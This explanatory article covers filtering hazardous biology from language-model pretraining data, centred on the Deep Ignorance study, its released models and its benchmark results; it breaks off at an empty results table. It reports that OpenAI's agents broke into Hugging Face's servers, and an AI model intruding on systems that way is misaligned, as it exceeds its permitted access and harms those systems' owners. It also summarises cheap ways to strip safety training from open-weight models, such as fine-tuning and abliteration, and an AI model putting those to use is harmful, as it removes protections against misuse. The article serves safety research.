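# Language models trained on data filtered of hazardous knowledge, and their open release

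## What a filtered base model is and why one would be released

A filtered base model is a language model whose developer removed text on a hazardous subject from the training data before training. So far the subject has mostly been biology that could help someone cause an outbreak. The developer may then publish the model for anyone to download, hoping that someone who removes all its safeguards will still learn little about the subject from it. The fullest public account is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

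### How a language model is made

A language model starts as a network of numerical parameters, called weights, set to random values. In pretraining, the developer splits a very large body of text (the pretraining corpus) into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them through the network. After each batch, the training program adjusts the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to the tokens that came next. Formally, training lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the tokens xₜ in the corpus. The network learns facts through this process rather than having them programmed in. It learns virology, as it learns French grammar, because doing so helps it predict some of the text in the corpus.

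A shorter stage called annealing, or mid-training, follows pretraining. In this stage, the developer gives more weight to high-quality and specialised text, which often includes scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues used 500 billion tokens for pretraining and 50 billion for annealing. These two stages produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. To make a chatbot, the developer then trains the model on examples of requests and good replies (instruction training) and on examples of harmful requests and polite refusals (refusal training). O'Brien and colleagues stopped before instruction training because their tests consisted of single questions and did not require fluent conversation.

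### What it means to publish the weights

With a closed model such as Claude, the company keeps the weights on its own machines, and users send text to the model and get replies. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the weights, so anyone can run the model on their own hardware and change it. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares an open-weight model to a helper that "you just get to take home".

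People have good reasons to want open-weight models, which are cheaper, keep data private, and let researchers look inside them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. Guardrails on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to reverse-engineer the attack, so its staff used open-weight models instead. The same month, CBS News reports, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

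The drawback of publishing a model is that the developer cannot take it back. Copies spread, nobody monitors their use, and no update reaches them all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones, so a capability that worries the developer of a closed model today will probably appear in an open-weight model before long.

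### Why refusal training protects a downloadable model poorly

A company that hosts a model can screen what users type, block an answer or close an account, in addition to relying on protections built into the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that the user of a downloaded model can disable all of these protections, including refusals. The developer of a downloadable model has to rely on whatever protections the weights contain, which for most models means refusal training.

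Refusal training changes how the model replies to a certain kind of request but changes little else. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a study of how deep refusals go, cites Qi and colleagues' (2024) argument that safety training often affects only the first few tokens of a reply. A model writes one token at a time, each conditioned on the ones before, so an apologetic opening leads to a refusal. If the opening is changed, the model may give the answer, because its weights still encode it. Jain and colleagues (2023), whom O'Brien and colleagues quote at the head of their paper, argued more broadly that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples) typically adds a thin "wrapper" over existing capabilities, and that a little more fine-tuning restores the hidden capabilities.

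An attacker therefore does not need to teach the model anything. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an attacker can fine-tune the model for a harmful use, delete the code that blocks such uses, or undo the earlier safety training. Another method, "abliteration", finds the patterns in the weights that identify a harmful request and cancels them. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that, in tests by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, abliteration cut the safety score of one small Llama model from Meta from 97 out of 100 to about 3.

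Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation FAR.AI, define the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. Refusal training can make the intact model look very safe without making the stripped model any safer, so a developer who tests only the intact model learns very little about what people could do with the model once it is released.

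### The record of post-training safeguards

Researchers had established most of this by 2024, largely on Meta's Llama 2 models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the main results. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computation. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Yang and colleagues removed safety training with only about one hundred examples. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning data weakened a model's safety training, so an ordinary user can break the safeguard by accident. Zhan and colleagues removed protections from a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service. Closed models can therefore have the same weakness, but public weights make the attack far cheaper, and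 the developer cannot reverse it.

The obvious response was to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Researchers call a safeguard tamper-resistant if it is hard to remove, and they usually measure the difficulty in fine-tuning steps, each step being one update of the weights on a batch of examples. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that refusal training gives way in a few steps, while a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, holds for hundreds. Even hundreds of steps on a rented processor are not much of an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparisons because it was expensive and delicate to run, and because earlier tests had found that it damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. They conclude from the literature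 up to 2025 that attackers could consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer.

The main post-training method compared with filtering is circuit breaking. It trains LoRA adapters at several layers of the network so that hazardous text produces internal activations at right angles to the original ones, while activations on harmless text stay the same. Circuit breaking aims to disrupt the model's processing of the hazardous subject altogether, whereas refusal training only teaches the model to decline. However, the adapters are still added to weights that were trained on the subject during pretraining.

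In 2026 a team at RAND, the American policy research organisation, evaluated several newer open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, called removing their safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost" and within reach of many capable actors. She gave no dollar figure, so her finding cannot be compared with Lermen's $200. She also cautioned that information is one small step towards a biological attack, because the attacker still has to obtain materials, build and test an agent, and release it. She thought it unclear whether anyone will ever build a properly tamper-resistant safeguard. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the robust protection of open-weight models as an unsolved problem.

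### The idea behind filtering

Every safeguard in that record is applied to a model that has already learned the hazardous subject, to hide or disrupt what it learned. Filtering instead removes documents on the subject from the corpus before training. Those documents then add nothing to the training loss, so no update pushes the weights towards predicting them. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, gives the example of a model that does not know how to make a bomb and so is unlikely to help much with one, even if it never refuses a request. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) cannot extract knowledge the model never learned.

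Filtering removes only some of a model's hazardous knowledge. No filter catches every document, and the model may infer some of what was removed from the general biology left in the corpus. Realistically, filtering makes the hazardous capability harder to restore. An attacker has to teach the model the subject, which takes hazardous text, computation and some skill, whereas undoing a refusal takes only a few examples. EleutherAI therefore claims resistance to tampering rather than robustness. It does not expect a filtered model to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data, but hopes that filtering will stop people who have little data. Filtering also doesn't prevent a user from pasting a scientific paper into the prompt and asking about it.

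Although the idea is simple, nobody tested it properly before 2025. EleutherAI's explanation is that pretraining costs more than most academic and non-profit groups can afford, and the companies that can afford it keep their training data secret, partly for competitive reasons and partly for fear of copyright suits. Some companies, including OpenAI in the documentation of its open-weight gpt-oss models, had said that they filtered for safety, but none had published its method, the amount of text it removed or a measurement of the effect.

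### Three things a filtering project can publish

A data-filtering project can publish a corpus, a filter or a trained model, and a team with a fixed term would have to decide early which of these to build.

The filtered corpus is the text that remains after the removals. It saves other developers the work of filtering, but only if they want to train on that particular text. If the unfiltered version is also public, anyone can compare the two and extract exactly the documents that the filter flagged as hazardous. EleutherAI could be open about its data because it worked with proxy knowledge, meaning material related to biological threats that experts consider safe to discuss and test in public. A project that filtered truly dangerous text would have to consider this risk more carefully.

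The filter is the software that selects which documents to remove, using a list of terms, perhaps a trained classifier, and thresholds for removal. It is the most portable of the three because a developer can run it on any corpus, including a private one. However, evidence that a filter worked on one data mixture does not show that it will work on another, where it may miss a good deal. The developer can find out only by training a model and testing it.

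The trained model supplies that evidence if it comes with an unfiltered twin, a second model that has the same architecture, training settings and number of training tokens and differs only in its data. Without the twin, a low score on a biology test might mean that the filter worked or that the model is weak. EleutherAI argues that comparing the two lets researchers attribute the difference to the filtering. Safety researchers can also compare the two networks internally to see what the missing documents changed. They can use the filtered model as a reference for "unlearning" methods, which try to delete a subject from a model that has already learned it, because the filtered model shows roughly what successful deletion should look like.

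Evaluators, who test models for dangerous capabilities, can also use the pair. They already know which model saw the hazardous material, so they can check whether a test detects the difference. Open-weight models need better evaluation. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026 against four evaluation practices that they consider proportionate to the risk. One family met all four, and most met none.

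Ordinary users are deliberately left off this list. O'Brien and colleagues did not try to compete with other models of similar size. They trained their 6.9-billion-parameter unfiltered model only until it answered half the questions correctly on WMDP-Bio, a public four-choice test of proxy knowledge about biological threats, and used the rest of their computing budget for filtering experiments. Releasing such a model does not in itself prevent attacks, because anyone with bad intentions can download something more capable. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". Filtering will reduce risk only if developers of much stronger open-weight models adopt it, and a small public model can contribute to that mainly as a demonstration and a test bed.

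### What the evidence has to settle

This makes it hard to judge whether such a release succeeded. EleutherAI counts filtering as tamper-resistant if, after an attack, the filtered model still scores below the unfiltered one on WMDP-Bio. This criterion is clear but relative, and it doesn't define a safe level of knowledge or how difficult an attack must be to deter anyone. A stricter standard would measure the worst a determined attacker could get out of the model, but according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, it remains unclear how to estimate that rigorously. One could also ignore test scores and judge the release by whether any developer adopted the filter.

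It is just as uncertain how long a release stays useful. The weights of a published model never change, while the tools for attacking it improve. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, warns that AI systems may help users restore capabilities that the makers of biological tools deliberately filtered out. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* goes further, arguing that once an AI agent can do the engineering, an attacker no longer needs expertise and only the expense of the attack protects the model. Developers also change their training data, so a filter built for the corpora of 2025 may work poorly or not at all on those of 2027.

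## How the training corpus is filtered and what has been released

O'Brien and colleagues filtered two bodies of text, one for pretraining and one for annealing. The pretraining text was 409,935,485 documents from DCLM, a collection of English-language web pages that its makers had already screened for quality. The annealing mixture held another 89 million documents. Half of its tokens came from DCLM pages that the model had not yet seen, and the rest came from scientific papers, Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site StackExchange and a large set of instructions with answers. They included more scientific text than a comparable open project had, so that the unfiltered model would do fairly well on WMDP-Bio and any effect of the filter would show.

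O'Brien and colleagues filtered the corpus in two stages, because 500 million documents are too many for people to read and running a large language model over all of them would be expensive. A keyword search covered every document, and a small classifier then evaluated those the search flagged.

### The labelled papers behind the filter

Both stages need examples of the text to remove. O'Brien and colleagues took theirs from the WMDP-Bio team, which had sorted papers from PubMed, the index of biomedical literature, into two sets. The "forget" set has 24,453 papers containing proxy knowledge, and the "retain" set has 66,360 papers on general biology.

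Using the existing forget set saved a great deal of work, but that set includes the papers from which the WMDP-Bio questions came, so the filter targeted the same material on which the models were later tested. A low score is therefore good evidence that the filter removed what WMDP-Bio covers, but much weaker evidence about hazardous biology that WMDP-Bio leaves out. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they took the existing test as their target and did not try to define the boundary of acceptable knowledge themselves. A team filtering for another hazard would first have to find or make a labelled set for it.

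### The blocklist

The keyword list came from 15,231 of the forget papers. O'Brien and colleagues gave each paper to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and prompted it to list scientific keywords that were unlikely to appear in general text. In a second round, they used the same model to check that each keyword, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. They then kept a keyword only if at least 40% of its occurrences across the proxy papers and the general biology papers were in the proxy papers. That left 6,178 keywords.

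The 40% rule lets a term stay on the list even if most of its occurrences are in harmless papers. The paper's random sample of 100 terms includes filoviruses (the family that contains Ebola), but also "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "vertebrate cells". One such word is poor evidence that a document is hazardous, so the filter acts only on documents that contain two or more terms from the list. (One sentence of the paper has "more than two" instead, so anyone rebuilding the filter should check the code.) This condition selects 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million web pages, and 9.36% of the annealing documents.

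### The classifier

A page with two listed terms might be a virology paper or a news story about a lockdown. To tell such pages apart, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small model that reads a text and returns a probability rather than a written reply. It did better than two older models of the same type, probably because it can take in 8,192 tokens at once. The pipeline splits longer documents into chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above a threshold, so a long document has more chances of being removed than a short one.

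The classifier's training set contained 198,184 documents, of which 67,517 counted as proxy knowledge. A classifier trained only on scientific papers may miss hazardous knowledge in a lecture transcript, a news article or an exam. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used a Llama model to rewrite every proxy paper, and a sample of the general biology papers, as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. They kept all versions of a paper in the same split of the data, so the classifier was never tested on a paraphrase of something it had trained on. They also added about 75,000 real DCLM pages that the blocklist had flagged, which Llama 3.3 70B labelled. Texts on cybersecurity, economics, physics, chemistry and law served as further harmless examples.

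The rewrites outnumbered the original proxy papers by three to one (45,801 to 15,231), and only 6,485 of the proxy examples were real web pages. So most of the classifier's training examples of hazardous text outside journals were written by a language model imitating a lecture or an exam. Another language model labeled the real web pages, with no expert involved.

### How much text each setting removes

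A developer can remove everything the blocklist flags, or use the classifier to decide which flagged documents to keep. The classifier's threshold determines how many are kept. In their main experiments, O'Brien and colleagues set it at 0.0105, so the pipeline removes a flagged document if the classifier gives any part of it slightly more than a 1% probability of containing proxy knowledge. They would rather remove too much than miss something.

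| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | not given in the list of models | 4.96% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

All of these settings remove whole documents, although other researchers have since tried removing individual tokens.

Every model had to train on 550 billion tokens, so O'Brien and colleagues had to make up for the text that filtering removed. In pretraining, the filtered models trained on the remaining text for slightly more than one pass. In annealing with the classifier, the researchers replaced the removed text with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the amount of science roughly steady. Otherwise, a filtered model might have done badly on biology only because it had trained on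 less science.

### Precision when hazardous text is rare

On held-out papers and their rewrites, the blocklist caught 98.02% of the hazardous documents (its recall), and 58.28% of the documents it flagged were hazardous (its precision). When O'Brien and colleagues added the web pages labelled by Llama to the test, recall was 98.21% and precision fell to 44.02%. They conclude that the filter probably removes the vast majority of proxy documents.

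I would be natural to read the second recall figure as a result for web text, but it cannot be one.

The test used only web pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not include any page that the blocklist missed. The paper's counts support this, since adding 1,027 correct catches and 6,637 false alarms to the first result gives almost exactly the second. The 98% figure therefore describes papers like the ones that supplied the keywords, along with rewrites of those papers. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how much hazardous material the blocklist misses on ordinary web pages.

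Precision needs care for another reason, which is that it depends on how common hazardous text is. If a filter has recall r and flags a fraction f of harmless documents, and a fraction π of all documents is hazardous, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

Suppose the filter's recall r is 98% and its false-positive rate f is 7.5%. On a balanced test of 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 harmless documents, it catches 980 of the hazardous ones and wrongly flags 75 of the harmless ones, for a precision of 93%. On a million web pages of which 1% are hazardous, the same filter catches 9,800 of the 10,000 hazardous pages but also flags 74,250 of the 990,000 harmless ones, so precision drops to about 12%. If only one page in a thousand is hazardous, precision is about 1%.

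The 1% case is close to what happened with DCLM. The hypothetical filter flags 8.4% of the million pages, and the real blocklist flagged 8.42%. Llama labelled 74,865 of the flagged web pages, 8,538 of them (11.4%) as containing proxy knowledge. If that sample was representative and Llama's labels were right, nearly nine in ten of the web pages that the blocklist removes are harmless. The published precision figures are higher because proxies made up 43% of the documents in the first test and 36% in the second. They are still well below 93% because many of the harmless documents in those tests were biology papers, which are much harder than ordinary web pages to tell apart from hazardous documents.

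*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports the same problem in a different corpus, Dolma 3. The project used a classifier to score documents for harmfulness of any kind, then had Claude Opus 4.6 relabel a sample. Of 975 documents that the classifier had predicted to be severe, Claude confirmed 2.7% and judged 61% benign. Typical false alarms were domain-registration lookups, safety data sheets and source code. Claude can be wrong too, but it would have to be wrong very often for the classifier's severe predictions to be reliable.

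The second stage of the *Deep Ignorance* pipeline should make the filtering more selective, and at a threshold of 0.5 it seems to. If 11.4% of the flagged pages contain proxy knowledge, those pages make up 0.96% of the pretraining corpus, close to the 0.94% that the classifier removed at that threshold. This is only weak support, because the classifier learned from the same Llama labels. At a threshold of 0.0105, the classifier is far less selective. O'Brien and colleagues print random samples of the documents removed at this setting, including an encyclopaedia entry on a basketball tournament cut short by Covid, a report on oil prices, a question about hiding the source code of .NET programs, and a French translation exercise that mentions drought monitoring. They suggest that translation tasks confuse the classifier because it trained only on English. They acknowledge that their filters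 probably have high false-positive rates, and they give no precision or recall for the classifier.

The false alarms did little damage to the models' general test scores, and O'Brien and colleagues came to think removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. That seems reasonable for a research model, but a developer who wants a good medical assistant may disagree, because the false alarms include papers on Crohn's disease and hepatitis B.

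### What the filtering costs

O'Brien and colleagues measured cost in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that the processors perform. The usual estimate for training a model with P parameters on D tokens is 6PD. Their own runs used about 8.32PD, mainly because their software recomputed some intermediate results to save memory:

8.32 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (5.50 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²² FLOP.

The filtering costs below are for the most expensive arrangement, with the classifier at work in both training stages.

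| Job | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Distilling Llama's judgements | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ |
| Generating synthetic documents | 1.33 × 10²⁰ |
| Training the classifier | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ |
| Filtering the pretraining data | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ |
| Filtering the annealing data | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ |
| Total | 2.62 × 10²⁰ |

Filtering took 2.62 × 10²⁰ floating-point operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² used for training. Using only the blocklist on the pretraining data lowers this to 0.61%. Half of the filtering compute went to generating synthetic documents, which a developer has to do only once. A developer who already had the classifier would need to run only the last two jobs, which take about 0.25% of the training compute. The percentage should also fall for larger models, because filtering compute depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model trained on it.

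The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, or roughly 2,900 processor-hours, while training one model took 15,632. Filtering therefore took about 18% as much processor time as training, compared with 0.83% when measured in FLOPs. O'Brien and colleagues do not discuss the difference. Their FLOP count leaves out the keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors, and any time the H100s spend waiting for data. The larger figure is more useful for a team that rents its machines by the hour, although one filtered corpus can be used to train any number of models.

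### The released models

EleutherAI published 18 models, all with 6.9 billion parameters. In their names, "pt" stands for pretraining, "anneal" for annealing and "e2e" (end to end) for both stages. "Strong" means filtering with the blocklist alone, and "weak" means filtering with the blocklist followed by the classifier. The suffix "cb" stands for circuit breaking, and "lat" for latent adversarial training, which trains the model while disturbing its internal activations in ways that tend to bring out the unwanted behaviour.

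| Repository name | Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Further treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| `deep-ignorance-unfiltered` | none | none | none |
| `deep-ignorance-e2e-strong-filter` | blocklist | blocklist | none |
| `deep-ignorance-strong-filter-pt-weak-filter-anneal` | blocklist | blocklist and classifier | none |
| `deep-ignorance-e2e-weak-filter` | blocklist and classifier | blocklist and classifier | none |
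| `deep-ignorance-e2e-extra-weak-filter` | classifier threshold 0.5 | classifier threshold 0.5 | none |
| `deep-ignorance-weak-filter-pt-strong-filter-anneal` | blocklist and classifier | blocklist | none |
| `deep-ignorance-pretraining-stage-unfiltered` | none | not annealed | none |
| `deep-ignorance-pretraining-stage-strong-filter` | blocklist | not annealed | none |
| `deep-ignorance-pretraining-stage-weak-filter` | blocklist and classifier | not annealed | none |
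| `deep-ignorance-pretraining-stage-extra-weak-filter` | classifier threshold 0.5 | not annealed | none |
| `deep-ignorance-unfiltered-cb` | none | none | circuit breaking |
| `deep-ignorance-strong-filter-pt-weak-filter-anneal-cb` | blocklist | blocklist and classifier | circuit breaking |
| `deep-ignorance-e2e-strong-filter-cb` | blocklist | blocklist | circuit breaking |
| `deep-ignorance-unfiltered-cb-lat` | none | none | both methods |
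| `deep-ignorance-strong-filter-pt-weak-filter-anneal-cb-lat` | blocklist | blocklist and classifier | both methods |
| `deep-ignorance-e2e-strong-filter-cb-lat` | blocklist | blocklist | both methods |
| `deep-ignorance-e2e-strong-filter-weak-knowledge-corrupted` | blocklist | blocklist | subtly false biology texts |
| `deep-ignorance-e2e-strong-filter-strong-knowledge-corrupted` | blocklist | blocklist | grossly altered biology texts |

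The full names matter because "weak filter" can refer to two different models. In the paper's main text and EleutherAI's blog post, the "Weak Filter" is `deep-ignorance-strong-filter-pt-weak-filter-anneal`, which uses the classifier only in annealing. Someone searching Hugging Face for a weak filter is more likely to pick `deep-ignorance-e2e-weak-filter`, which uses the classifier throughout. The paper's list of models marks the second model, but not the first, as part of the main experiments. This is probably a mistake, since the main text links to the first model and the reported scores fit it better.

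EleutherAI also released checkpoints from training, so researchers can track when a model learns a piece of knowledge. According to the model card for *deep ignorance unfiltered*, there are 101 checkpoints for each pretraining-stage model and 11 for each annealing-stage model. EleutherAI has published at least one other repository, `neox-ckpt-deep-ignorance-pretraining-stage-strong-filter`, which has no model card and is not on the paper's list.

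### Which data EleutherAI published

The two training mixtures on Hugging Face are unfiltered. O'Brien and colleagues describe `deep-ignorance-annealing-mix` there as the original annealing dataset, which "is not filtered". EleutherAI's page lists 410 million rows for the other, `deep-ignorance-pretraining-mix`. That matches the number of documents before filtering, whereas the blocklist would have left about 375 million. In the paper, O'Brien and colleagues write that they withheld their "dataset of filtered pretraining data" out of caution. This could mean the text that passed the filter or the text it removed, but the datasets they list include neither.

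Withholding the removed data makes little practical difference, because the filtering code and the original mixture are both public, so anyone can rerun the filter and recover both the kept and the removed data. The trained classifier is not among the released models, but training another takes little work, and researchers can apply for access to the forget papers. An attacker would gain little from the removed data anyway, since most of it is harmless and the forget papers are a far better collection of the hazardous material.

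A project that filtered truly dangerous text might have to keep either its filter or the unfiltered text private, because people could use a precise filter to find dangerous documents in a public corpus. Outsiders could then check less of the project's work.

There seems to be no public pretraining corpus filtered for hazardous knowledge, from EleutherAI or anyone else, though a small release could easily have gone unnoticed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes the most similar corpus, which was filtered with a two-stage blocklist to remove discussion of AI systems, including villainous ones from science fiction. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, slightly more than the biology blocklist flagged in DCLM. The filtering was meant to change how a model behaves and did not target dangerous science.

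### The objection that filters serve censors

Nothing in the pipeline is specific to biology. If someone replaced the virology papers with articles about a massacre, the same steps would produce a corpus with little trace of the massacre. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, object more generally that alignment methods (the techniques developers use to make a model conform to chosen values) work equally well whoever chooses the values.

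They consider data filtering the most demanding of these techniques for a censor because it requires control of the whole training process, a great deal of computation and skilled staff. They also think it has the deepest effect on what a model knows. Citing a 2024 *Financial Times* article, they report that Chinese AI companies already compile keyword lists to filter politically "problematic" text from their training data. Censorship can also affect other countries' models. Studies they cite found that Western models gave censored answers when prompted in Simplified Chinese, because state censorship had shaped the public text in that language.

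Ball and Hackemann also describe a libertarian view that jailbreaks are a kind of insurance for freedom, much as private networks let people get around internet censorship. Filtering largely removes that insurance, because a jailbreak can extract little of the filtered knowledge from the model.

Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, and they raise some objections to their own argument. One is that governments have blunter tools, such as banning a model outright. Another is that courts and legislation limit this kind of abuse in liberal democracies. They doubt that the law offers much protection where the rule of law is weak or the state is itself the censor.

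The Chinese filtering that they describe was under way by 2024, a year before *Deep Ignorance* appeared, so censors did not learn about keyword lists from EleutherAI. But the paper could give them evidence that filtering takes little compute, does little harm to general ability and is hard to reverse. Filtering may not work equally well on everything a censor dislikes. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it suppresses precise facts found in a small number of documents, but not general tendencies such as toxicity. If they are right, it would be easier to remove knowledge of an event from a model than a political outlook.

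One of Ball and Hackemann's main proposals is that developers disclose their data and methods, at least to independent auditors. EleutherAI's release largely meets this proposal, because anyone can rerun the filter on the original text and read what it removes.

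## Comparisons of filtered and unfiltered language models

O'Brien and colleagues judged their filter mainly by WMDP-Bio, the public test of proxy knowledge. Subject specialists wrote its 1,273 four-choice questions, which cover six topics: dual-use virology (research that could help either medicine or a weapons programme), bioweapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics, enhanced pandemic pathogens, viral vectors, and expanding access. One question is which viral vector (a virus adapted to carry genes into cells) works well in both dividing and non-dividing cells. Random guessing scores about 25%.

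The questions test factual knowledge, not whether a model can interpret images or use software tools on its own. O'Brien and colleagues note that real biological risk may depend on abilities like these. A low score is evidence that a model lacks certain facts, but it is far from enough to show that the model is safe.

### Shortcuts in WMDP-Bio

O'Brien and colleagues found that someone who knows no biology can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, well above the 25% expected from random guessing. This is presumably because the question writers took more care to make the right answer complete. For example, in a question about the polymerase of influenza viruses, the enzyme that copies their genes, the correct answer is the longest of the four and the only one that mentions copying the RNA genome.

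O'Brien and colleagues gave three large language models the answer choices from WMDP without the questions, to test how often such clues would lead them to the right answer. Llama 3.3 70B picked the right answer 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised the test, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024.

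A model that knew nothing about the hazardous subject might still score close to 50% by guessing well, which would make the filter seem to have failed.

### Two repaired versions of the test

O'Brien and colleagues made their "robust" multiple-choice test by dropping the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the choices alone, which left 868. If the models' correct answers had been independent of each other, all three would have been correct on about 14% of the questions (0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501). All three were correct on 32%, so they were probably responding to the same clues.

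The 868 questions in the robust test are harder to guess, but guessing can still score above 25%. Llama 3.3 correctly guessed about 696 of the original 1,273 answers. Subtracting the 405 dropped questions leaves about 291 correct out of 868, or 33.5%. The same subtraction gives 28.7% for Llama 4 Scout and 26.8% for OLMo 2. A score of around 30% on the robust test could therefore come from guessing alone.

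In the cloze version, the model never sees the choices together. The evaluator attaches each answer in turn to the question and computes the average log-probability that the model assigns to the answer's tokens:

score(answer) = (1/L) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | question, earlier tokens of the answer),

where L is the number of tokens in the answer. The highest-scoring answer counts as the model's choice. Every extra token lowers the sum, so without the division by L, long answers would lose merely for being long. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find 197 questions that do not work in this format, such as those with "Both A and C" among the answers. That left 1,076 questions.

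The cloze questions are much harder. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a widely used model of similar size, scored 72.43% on all of WMDP-Bio, 64.63% on the robust questions and 46.28% on the cloze questions.

### How far filtering lowered the scores

All the models share the architecture of EleutherAI's Pythia 6.9B and were trained on 550 billion tokens each, so they differ only in the content of their training text. The unfiltered model scored 52.79% on the full WMDP-Bio benchmark, far below Llama 3.1's score, probably because it was trained on much less text.

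The table gives the scores for each combination of filters. "Blocklist" means the blocklist alone, and "classifier" means the blocklist followed by the classifier at a threshold of 0.0105.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Robust multiple choice | Share of above-chance score removed | Cloze | Share of above-chance score removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 42.97% | – | 36.34% | – |
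| blocklist | blocklist | 35.37% | 42% | 24.44% | all |
| blocklist | classifier | 33.99% | 50% | 26.77% | 84% |
| classifier | classifier | 35.25% | 43% | 25.74% | 93% |
| classifier | blocklist | 36.75% | 35% | 25.19% | 98% |

The shares are worth calculating because a model with no knowledge still scores about 25%, so a filter can remove only what lies above that. If U is the unfiltered model's score and F the filtered model's, then

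share removed = (U − F) / (U − 25).

In the strictest setting, which uses the blocklist alone in both stages, filtering removed (42.97 − 35.37) / (42.97 − 25) = 7.60 / 17.97, or 42%, of the unfiltered model's above-chance score on the multiple-choice test. On the cloze test, it removed (36.34 − 24.44) / (36.34 − 25) = 11.90 / 11.34, or 105%. The cloze share exceeds 100% because the filtered model happened to score slightly below chance, so the filter removed all of the knowledge that test could measure. Someone who ran only the multiple-choice test would conclude that more than half of the knowledge survived, even though the cloze test detected none.

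### Why the two tests disagree

The multiple-choice test probably understates the effect of filtering, because some of the filtered model's remaining score comes from guessing. If that model could guess as well as Llama 3.3, it would score 33.5% by guessing instead of 25%, and filtering would have removed 80% of the score above guessing instead of 42%. A model a tenth of the size probably guesses less well, so the true share is likely between the two. The filtered model certainly picks up some of the clues, since it scored 49.14% on the 405 dropped questions. The unfiltered model scored 73.33% on them, which suggests that using the clues also requires some knowledge of biology.

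The cloze test may overstate the effect of filtering, because it is not very sensitive for small models. Google's Gemma-3 4B beats the unfiltered model by nine points on the robust questions (52.42% against 43.20%) but scores about the same on the cloze questions (36.15% against 36.34%). So a model can be better at recognising right answers among alternatives without rating them more highly on their own. The unfiltered model also scores only 11 points above chance on the cloze test, so a filtered model could easily fall to chance while retaining some knowledge of the subject.

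The filtered models might also have done badly because the filter had removed exam-style text, leaving them unfamiliar with the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and one filtered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, which they had screened with the blocklist to remove hazardous biology. Both models gained about two points on the robust questions. The gap between them was 9.7 points before fine-tuning and 9.8 after, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain it.

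The researchers also tried to draw out hidden knowledge with prompts. One attack put 16 questions with correct answers before each test question, and another used an automated search to find a string of characters that made the model more likely to answer correctly. Under the 16-question attack, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered model, and they held up particularly well on the cloze test. Before anyone altered the weights, circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of a subject, did slightly better than filtering on ordinary multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on cloze questions.

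Together, the results make it likely that filtering removed well over half of the knowledge that WMDP-Bio covers, but they don't show that it removed all of that knowledge.

### Effects on general ability

O'Brien and colleagues used four standard tests to check for side effects. MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects, LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick a sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

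| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
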